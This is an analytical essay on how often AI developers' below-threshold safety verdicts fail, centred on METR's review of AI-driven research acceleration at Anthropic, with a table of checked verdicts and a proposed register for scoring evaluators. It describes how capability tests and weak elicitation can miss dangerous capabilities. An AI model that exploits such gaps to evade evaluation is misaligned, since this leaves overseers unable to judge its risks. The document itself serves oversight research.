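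AI assistants could double a company's pace without replacing anyone, so a model might dramatically speed up work long before it could replace the staff. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described Claude as able to match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. This is good evidence that Claude could not replace Anthropic's researchers, but it doesn't show how much faster they worked with Claude's help.

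### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill. Anthropic therefore based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 respondents at random and all of them had agreed, as many as 17% of its staff could have disagreed.

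METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This criticism is more serious because a larger survey would not have fixed the oversight.

Productivity surveys have a poor reputation for good reason. In a separate study of AI use, METR (2026) called them flawed but useful, and thought their worst problem was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In an earlier Claude system card, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, did not believe these figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

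The Opus 4.6 verdict is best classed as unsupported rather than wrong, because METR did not show that the model had reached the threshold.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

By April 2026, Anthropic was also judging its models by how fast they improved. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A straight line fitted to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress at that rate.

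Anthropic attributed this jump to people, so it did not count it as AI speeding up research. Staff interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances "without significant aid" from the models then available. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public.

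The interviews were a reasonable place to start, since the researchers knew what they had done. But they had to estimate how the work would have gone without AI, and productivity surveys are unreliable because they depend on the same kind of estimate.

Anthropic had a better argument with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error, so Mythos Preview's jump had not carried over to the next public model. However, Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview. A company's fastest progress shows in its best models, so a weaker model released later is little evidence of how fast that progress is.

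In August, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July, including an unreleased one codenamed Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July without declaring the threshold reached. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and again concluded that the model was below the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 system card, it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. In the card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated a factor of about 1.7.

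A speed-up of "at least 1.5" could still be 2, so Anthropic needed either an upper limit on the speed-up or a good argument that AI had caused only part of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It reviewed test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency and surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

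METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast scores on Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range expresses the team's uncertainty, although thezvi presents it as a confidence interval. Most people on the project accepted the central estimate, but some disagreed.

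The index has no natural unit, so taking a ratio of slopes means assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If a recent point represented only three quarters as much progress as an older one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4. METR also warned that the index may overstate overall progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

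Other choices affect the estimate just as much. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's own progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR listed a slow early period among the reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up.

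It also had reasons to suspect an underestimate. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report, some growth rates had recently increased again, and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

### Public models on the old trend

thezvi concedes that a reader looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make this argument harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included data from newer, unreleased models.

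The internal data is better evidence about Anthropic's pace, since a company may hold back its best model or release a cheaper one. But outsiders can't run unreleased models to confirm their scores, and they don't know whether those models were tested with the same tools and budgets as older ones. Better tools and larger budgets can raise a score without any change in the model, as Meta's and AISI's tests showed.

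AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because they were already common before October 2025.

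The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if no single company's growth rate does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as its share of the total increased. METR avoided this problem by studying one company.

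### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Ruling out training compute does not by itself show that AI was the cause, because more staff, better data or a few good human ideas could also speed up progress.

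If progress is *r* times as fast as before and AI caused a share *s* of the increase, the speed-up attributable to AI is

1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

With *r* = 1.9 and *s* = 0.8, the formula gives 1.72, which is below Anthropic's threshold of 2. The table shows the results for other estimates.

| Estimate | Overall speed-up | Attributable to AI at a 50% share | Attributable to AI at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
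| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | At least 1.25 | At least 1.40 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| METR, main estimate from the index | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| METR, top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 |

If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace, the overall speed-up would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2. METR's confidence interval includes 2.25. Treated as a rough probability distribution, the interval implies about a 40% chance that Anthropic's overall speed-up had reached 2 and about a 20% chance that it had reached 2.25.

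The threshold in the July policy covers a model that could *plausibly* account for a doubling, and a 20% chance may be enough to count as plausible. Anthropic could therefore have crossed its threshold as written, even if it was right that AI had probably not doubled its pace.

The share is also ambiguous. Suppose AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast and other improvements make it 1.2 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of 1.92. Without AI, the speed-up would fall to 1.2, so AI seems responsible for 78% of the gain. Without the other improvements, it would fall to 1.6, so they seem responsible for 35%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each cause increases the effect of the other. AI's share here is nearly 80%, although AI by itself speeds up progress only 1.6-fold.

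### From faster employees to faster progress

METR also had informal Slack polls in which employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

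Speeding up researchers' work speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because researchers still need computing power for experiments and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making the staff's work four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that an engineering speed-up of 1.6 times produces an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

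One way to extend Redwood Research's estimate is to assume that progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed. In the estimate, making labour 4 times as fast makes progress 1.75 times as fast, so the power is about 0.40. AI would then have to make the staff's work about 5.6 times as fast (2^(1/0.40)) to double the pace of progress.

The employees' figure of 12 would imply a speed-up of about 2.7, well over the threshold. If they overestimated their productivity by a factor of two, the speed-up would be about 2.1, still slightly over the threshold. If they overestimated by a factor of three, it would be about 1.75, which is below it. An error of that size is entirely possible, so the polls can't show whether Anthropic reached the threshold.

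Measuring output avoids some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 under the assumption above.

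### How long a doubling has to last

Anthropic's requirement that a speed-up be sustained is meant to exclude isolated jumps, but the result depends on the period over which progress is measured. On the old trend, Anthropic would gain 3.4 points in three months. Mythos Preview's extra 5.8 points bring that to 9.2, or 2.7 times the usual progress. With the same jump, progress is 1.85 times the usual amount over six months and about 1.4 times over a year.

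Changing the period could therefore move a model from above the threshold to below it without any new evidence. A year seems a sensible minimum for a company that releases several models annually, but a developer that waits that long to confirm a speed-up might learn about it too late to prepare.

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show when progress sped up. Anthropic's pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, in which case it never doubled. It could also have climbed steadily from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, which gives the same average. The pace would then have doubled by about the end of April 2026, almost five months before the Opus 5.5 verdict. METR's estimate of about 2 for October makes such a steep climb less likely, though it is still within the range that would not have surprised the team.

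### METR's findings and Ajeya Cotra's reading

METR's study covers the speed of progress and its causes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it "looks like" the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi).

Her reading is a fair interpretation of a threshold that includes the word "plausibly". It is harder to defend if the policy requires a best estimate of at least 2 for the part attributable to AI, because METR's public estimates of that part are about 1.7 or 1.8. The evidence Anthropic redacted might support a higher figure, but readers can't check this.

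METR as an organisation was more cautious in a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considered it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. A model can cross this threshold without being an immediate danger, since an early warning is meant to come first.

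METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data, so it had a much better basis for this criticism than an outside reader.

### What Anthropic redacted and how it responded

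METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

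METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also found the unpublished evidence hard to interpret, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Full publication would have let other researchers test METR's estimate of AI's share, on which the verdict largely depends, though it might not have settled the disagreement.

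Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day METR published. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes him one of the two people who decide its verdicts. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much.

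McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to hide research methods, but it doesn't apply to the numbers needed to interpret the threshold, such as the minimum period for a sustained speed-up.

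He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at the company and on where it stood in relation to its policy.

### Was the September verdict wrong when made?

METR's study began 41 days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and continued for 37 days afterwards, so some of its evidence did not exist when Anthropic made the verdict. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If only Model 4 raised the pace above the threshold, the September verdict was true at the time but is now out of date.

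Two facts point towards an earlier date. METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July, ten weeks before the verdict, had already crossed the threshold. The evidence also lags behind the cause, because a new model's score reflects research that people did with the help of older models before its training ended. If AI had doubled the pace of progress visible in October, the models responsible for much of that progress probably existed before 22 September.

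Anthropic's staff also had stronger unreleased models, and one of them could have crossed the threshold while Opus 5.5 remained below it. In that case, the system card would be right about Opus 5.5 but would mislead outsiders about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The Opus 5.5 verdict is unresolved. The best public estimates put the speed-up attributable to AI slightly below 2, but they are uncertain enough that it could have been well above 2 when Anthropic made its decision. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to state how long a speed-up must last, which period it is comparing with, and how likely a doubling must be to count as plausible. It would also need separate estimates for Opus 5.5 and for the unreleased models its staff were using on 22 September.

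## How often verdicts failed and why the count is uncertain

The seven cases contain eleven claims that someone later checked. One was probably wrong when made, and one has held up so far. The other nine were out of date, poorly supported or impossible to settle on the public evidence. These numbers are not an error rate for verdicts in general, because most of the claims attracted attention only after something cast doubt on them.

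### Eleven claims and how long they lasted

Developers often repeat a verdict for several models in a row. The table therefore gives the time to each check from both the first verdict in the series and the latest one before the check.

| Claim | Date of verdicts | Check | Time from first verdict | Time from latest verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: language models unlikely to disrupt hacking | April 2024 | Glazunov and Brand, June 2024 | 2 months | 2 months | Unsupported |
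| RAND: 2025 chatbots did not get most novices through the harder attacks | May 2026 | Sperisen and colleagues, June 2026 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Overtaken |
| RAND, read broadly: 2025 models could not do so with any public tool | May 2026 | Sperisen and colleagues, June 2026 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Unresolved |
| OpenAI: below High in biology | February and April 2025 | Laboratory trial with novices, February 2026 | 12 months | 10 months | Unresolved |
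| OpenAI: below High in cyber | November and December 2025 | OpenAI's tests of a successor, February 2026 | 11 weeks | 7 weeks | Overtaken |
| OpenAI: below Critical in cyber | April and June 2026 | OpenAI's tests of a successor, September 2026 | 4 months | 2 months | Overtaken |
| Anthropic: Claude seemed unable to run mostly autonomous attacks | September 2025 | Anthropic's report on espionage, November 2025 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | Probably wrong when made |
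| Anthropic: no catastrophic cyber risk | May and September 2025 | Anthropic's report on espionage, November 2025 | 6 months | 6 weeks | Unresolved |
| METR: OpenAI's next models would pose little risk | August and November 2025 | METR's later measurements, to April 2026 | 8 months | 5 months | Forecast upheld for the models METR measured |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold | February 2026 | METR, May 2026 | 3 months | 3 months | Unsupported |
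| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 below the AI research threshold | February to September 2026 | METR, November 2026 | 9 months | 6 weeks | Unresolved |

The median time to a check was about three months from the first verdict and seven weeks from the latest. The first figure measures how long a company had held the same position, and the second measures how long its latest verdict had stood. The second figure will always be short for a developer that releases a model every few weeks, however good its verdicts are.

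The time between a verdict and its check also depends on which event counts as the check. A difficult virology test followed OpenAI's April verdict on biology within weeks, but the laboratory trial took ten months to appear. RAND's verdict appears to have been reversed in only four weeks, but Sperisen and colleagues describe their findings as covering AI capabilities as of April 2026, so they may have run the agent before the first study came out.

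### Common outcomes and their causes

Four of the eleven claims are unresolved, three are overtaken and two are unsupported. There is only one probable example of a claim that was "wrong when made", and no certain one.

All three overtaken claims became outdated because successor models arrived quickly, although RAND's re-test also replaced the chatbot with an agent. Weak elicitation explains why Meta's verdict failed and probably contributed to Anthropic's mistake about autonomous attacks.

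When a threshold was vague, it was usually impossible to tell whether the verdict was right. Three of the four unresolved claims are unresolved because they depend on undefined terms (meaningful help, catastrophic risk and a sustained speed-up). The fourth is the broad reading of RAND's study.

Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 was flawed in a different way, because it relied on a weak staff survey. According to METR, Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. By May, however, METR had tested the model itself and had seen no public reports of the model automating a key field of research, so it agreed that the risk was very low. Counting such a verdict as an error would be unfair to the developer.

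The share of failures depends heavily on such choices. It is one in eleven if only verdicts that were wrong when made are counted as failures. Including unsupported verdicts raises it to three in eleven, and including overtaken ones as well raises it to six in eleven. Five of the seven cases contain at least one failure of some kind.

### Verification bias

Even with an agreed definition of failure, the table would give a distorted rate because of verification bias, which arises when people check only some results and don't choose them at random. For example, doctors may order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looked suspicious. The scan's error rate among those patients can then differ greatly from its error rate among everyone scanned.

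Suppose developers issue 40 below-threshold verdicts. Outsiders recheck 10 of them and find that 6 fail. The failure rate is 60% among the verdicts they checked, but the six known failures are only 15% of all 40. The true overall rate depends on the share *u* of the 30 unchecked verdicts that would also fail:

overall failure rate = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × *u* = 0.15 + 0.75*u*

The overall failure rate ranges from 15%, if none of the 30 unchecked verdicts would fail, to 90%, if all of them would. If a tenth of them would fail, the rate is 22.5%. Checking more verdicts that already look doubtful would narrow this range only slowly, whereas checking a random sample of the 30 would give a direct estimate of *u*.

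The 60% is probably too high, because researchers have more reason to recheck a verdict that looks doubtful, and readers are more likely to hear about a reversal than a confirmation. The figure could also be biased downward, because developers control access to unreleased models and internal data, and a company that doubts its own verdict may be slower to give outside researchers access.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it can be to say why a check took place. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the company started the process with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so the check was chosen because a change was likely. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, so they weren't looking for a failure.

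### Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, a verdict that outsiders supported

Some verdicts pass outside review and attract little attention. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Amazon's model was below the company's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR reviewed the AI research verdict and agreed with it.

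METR relied mainly on scores from standard benchmarks and transcripts of the model attempting METR's own RE-Bench tasks, all supplied by Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out severely weak elicitation and put an upper limit on how long the company could have been using the model internally before release. METR's published statement doesn't mention any tests that METR ran itself. If Amazon had used a poor scaffold, METR might have noticed from the transcripts, but it could not have seen how the model would perform with a better one.

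The verdict is still believable because the model was so far from the threshold that an evaluator could have missed a good deal of its capability and still been right. Amazon's framework defines the threshold as replacing human researchers and fully automating the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. On one RE-Bench task, Nova 2.0 Lite tried to repair a damaged language model by copying in part of another one, but did not resolve the size mismatch. On another, it kept redesigning a model but overlooked the need to train it.

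In Amazon's summary, Krishna and colleagues wrote that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release", but METR's statement covers only the AI research threshold. The consultancy Nemesys Insights assessed the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a study of nearly 800 people. It placed the model below the overall threshold, but found that the model meaningfully improved the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring.

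The verdict on Nova would be the second upheld verdict in the table if it were included, and there may be many more like it. But Amazon chose to publish METR's statement, and outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable reviews other developers have kept private.

### Ten checks without a failure

Suppose someone picked ten verdicts at random, rechecked them, and found that all ten held up. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each verdict fails with probability *p* and the verdicts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

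*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If ten checks find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, so an evaluator with a perfect record could still be wrong about one verdict in four. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 checks without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a wrong verdict, but a recheck with limited effort can miss one, just as the original test did. Even with Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the mixed memory flaws rose from about 0.6 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand let it take 32 steps per attempt instead of 16. If rechecks detect only 70% of wrong verdicts, the upper bound after ten clean checks rises from 26% to 37%.

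### Verdicts that rest on earlier verdicts

The least realistic assumption in that calculation is that the verdicts are independent. Many models pass partly because an earlier model passed. A developer can clear a new model by showing that it is less capable than one already judged safe, or about as capable and protected by similar safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this a relative capability assessment.

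Clearing a new model by comparing it with an older one judged below the threshold saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a weak model. But the comparison shows only how the two models rank. If the verdict on the old model was wrong, the new model can pass the comparison and still be above the threshold. Any third model a developer clears by comparison with the second has the same problem.

Suppose a developer tests one model, with a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, and then clears four similar models by comparison. The expected number of wrong verdicts among the five is 0.5, the same as with five separate tests at the same error rate. But separate tests would have a 41% chance of at least one error and almost no chance of five, while the inherited verdicts have a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance that all five are wrong. A good record on such a group is therefore little more evidence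 than one good verdict. If the ten clean checks above came from two groups of five, they would count as only two independent checks, and the upper bound would rise from 26% to 78%.

Using the same test on different models can have a similar effect, even when the developer or evaluator runs it afresh on each one. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR warned that the errors in its measurements of different models are highly correlated, because they come largely from the choice of tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizons of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 by about 28%. Those tasks had made both estimates too low, though METR could still be fairly confident about which model was better.

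Small differences between a tested model and its relatives can also matter. Amazon's Nova Act service, which automates tasks in a web browser, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues treat their results for Nova 2.0 Lite as indicative of the custom version too. They may well be right, but customising a model to act on web pages could improve some of the skills that the original tests measured.

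False alarms can also carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology "like other recent models" and gave it the same biology safeguards as GPT-5. If ChatGPT agent was not above the threshold in July 2025, some of its successors may have been wrongly treated as High too.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that comparisons become less reliable as models approach a threshold. It reports that many developers decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much elapsed time, will trigger a fuller assessment. A full assessment breaks the chain of comparisons only if it measures the new model directly against the threshold, using tests that don't share the faults of the old ones.

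### Recent verdicts have had less time to fail

A verdict from last month has had little time to fail. Counting it as a success would make the failure rate look too low, but leaving it out until it is older would discard the evidence that it has lasted a month. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, handles this by including each verdict only for the period in which it has been observed.

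In an invented set of ten verdicts, two fail after two months. Four others have not failed but are only four months old. Of the remaining four, one fails after six months and three have not failed after a year.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated share that fail within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Count every verdict that hasn't failed as a success | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Leave out the four young verdicts | 3 of 6 | 50% |
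| Survival analysis | 1 − (8/10 × 3/4) | 40% |

The last method multiplies the shares of verdicts that survive each age at which any failed. At two months, eight of ten verdicts survive. At six months, only four of the remaining verdicts are old enough to observe, and three of them survive. The estimated chance of lasting a year is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

This method assumes that recent verdicts will fail at the same rate as older ones. That is doubtful in a field where the pace of progress changes, since faster progress would make recent verdicts go out of date sooner. The method also needs a record of every verdict, including those that nobody has challenged. The eleven claims in the table don't provide one, since each was included because someone later checked it.

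Survival analysis must also separate verdicts that were overtaken from those that were wrong when made. The time to failure depends on the pace of development for the first kind, but for the second it measures only how long the error went unnoticed.

One kind of failure can also hide the other. GPT-5.2-Codex had a successor after seven weeks, and outsiders then had much less reason to pay for tests of what the older model could do. Some models that now count as overtaken may therefore have been above the threshold all along. The simplest correction is to stop observing a verdict once a successor overtakes it, but this assumes that overtaken verdicts were wrong when made about as often as the rest. That could easily be false, because a model close to the threshold is both harder to judge and more likely to have a successor that crosses it.

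### A model of missed dangers

The table also leaves out every failure that nobody has discovered. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how such failures arise. They place dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that testers report the highest level at which a test detects something. Each level has a detection rate, *r*, which is high where there are many good tests and low where there are few. If the threshold is at *y*\* and an AI system's true level is *y*, the chance that testing misses the crossing is

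exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

A test of dangerous capabilities can show that a system has crossed the threshold only if the test's difficulty lies between the threshold and the system's true level. Passing an easier test doesn't show that the system has reached the threshold, and the system fails harder tests.

With a threshold of 5 and a constant detection rate of 0.5, testing misses a system at level 10 with probability e^(−2.5), or about 8%, and a system at level 6 with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Even fairly good testing is therefore likely to give a below-threshold verdict to a system that has only just crossed the threshold.

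In another scenario, Bova and colleagues let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if testers lacked the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to about 40%. If the threshold lies above level 6, the chance exceeds 80%.

When the harder tests disappear, the average delay before testers detect a crossing falls from 1.5 steps of AI progress to 1.27, even though they miss four times as many crossings. The average falls because it includes only the crossings that testers eventually detect, and they detect most of those early. The times in the table of real cases have the same limitation. A median of seven weeks to a check may mean that outsiders test verdicts quickly, or that errors which take longer to find have not been found yet.

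Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but concluded that they could not work out real detection rates from them. Their model also excludes false alarms and assumes that new tests are independent of old ones, which is optimistic when testers reuse the same tasks and scaffolds. Detecting a danger isn't always enough to change a verdict. Bova and colleagues warn that developers working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

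In another simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as competition grows. The test estimates track the systems' true abilities well for a while but fall far behind soon after the systems cross the threshold. An evaluator could build a long record of correct verdicts early on and still miss the crossing, so even an accurate error rate for past verdicts might be a poor guide to the next one.

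## Keeping a register of verdicts and scoring evaluators

No complete public list of below-threshold verdicts seems to exist. Anyone who wants to know how often these verdicts are wrong has to search system cards, and usually starts with verdicts already in dispute. A register could avoid this verification bias if its staff entered every verdict on the day the developer issued it and later re-tested a random sample. If evaluators also had to state how likely each verdict was to be wrong, readers could check those estimates against the re-test results.

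### What each entry should record

An entry starts with the exact model version and the full text of the threshold from the policy in force on the day of the verdict, because developers revise both models and thresholds. It then lists the evidence: the tests, the scores, and any pass marks staff set beforehand.

The register needs a separate field for elicitation, covering the scaffold, the number of attempts, the tokens allowed for each, any further training, and the staff time. For outside evaluators, it should also cover access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that would fit here, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At AL1, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. AL2 adds some view of the model's internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access,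 including fine-tuning. The field should also record how long evaluators had with the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Anthropic probably misjudged on autonomous attacks. A reader who sees "AL1, four days" in an entry would know to give a failed test little weight.

The probability of error has to be a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good, according to *Value of Precision* (2017), a study of forecasting in foreign policy. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.5 was "very unlikely" to enable catastrophic cyber operations is vague in the same way. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel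 and Barnes, 2014) quotes a Canadian forecast in which "very unlikely" stood for one chance in ten. Most people would be alarmed by a one-in-ten chance of enabling a catastrophe, but perhaps not by one in a thousand.

If an evaluator gives no probability, the register's staff shouldn't guess one. *Too soon to tell* comments on an American study in which readers assigned probabilities to intelligence reports. The readers' probabilities were strongly correlated with their own opinions about the events, so scores based on them may have measured the readers as much as the reports.

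Evaluators should give two probabilities, one that the verdict was wrong when made and one that a successor model will make it outdated before it expires. A single figure would mix the quality of the testing with the speed of AI development.

Every verdict also needs conditions under which it expires. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For a verdict, the list might include "customers can't fine-tune the model" and "no public scaffold does much better than ours". Nobody should rely on a lapsed verdict for a current decision, though lapsing doesn't mean the verdict was wrong when it was made.

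The resolution rule states in advance what evidence, by what date, would make the verdict count as right or wrong. The next field lists who issued the verdict and who will apply the rule. Those applying the rule should work for neither the developer nor the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could run the register. METR and AISI would be poor choices despite their expertise, because the register would be used to score their work.

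The last field lists later checks, including those that found nothing.

### One entry, filled in

OpenAI's verdict that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High for cyberattacks would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as released in November 2025 |
| Threshold | OpenAI High, cyber: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
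| Evidence | Missed the pass marks on professional capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench. Passed six of eight Cyber Range scenarios. Solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges and none of the six hardest |
| Elicitation | 12 attempts per capture-the-flag exercise, single attempts on CVE-Bench, 16 attempts per Cyber Range scenario. OpenAI used compaction, but Irregular had little time to try it |
| Probability of error | None stated |
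| Expiry date | None stated. OpenAI expected its models to reach High "in the near future" |
| Resolution rule | None stated |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommended the verdict to OpenAI's leaders. Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of settling it later |
| Later checks | February 2026: OpenAI ran the model on four harder scenarios, and it failed all four. The same month, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
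| Outcome | Overtaken. No check has shown that it was wrong when made |

A later checker would most need the three fields marked "none stated". In November 2025, OpenAI could have written a rule like this: "The verdict is wrong if, by November 2026, an independent team gets these weights to break into at least 5 of 20 reasonably hardened networks with tools that are public today and at most $500 of computing per network. It is upheld if two teams each try for four weeks and fail. Otherwise it is unresolved." People could then have argued about the numbers 5, 20 and $500 before anyone knew the result.

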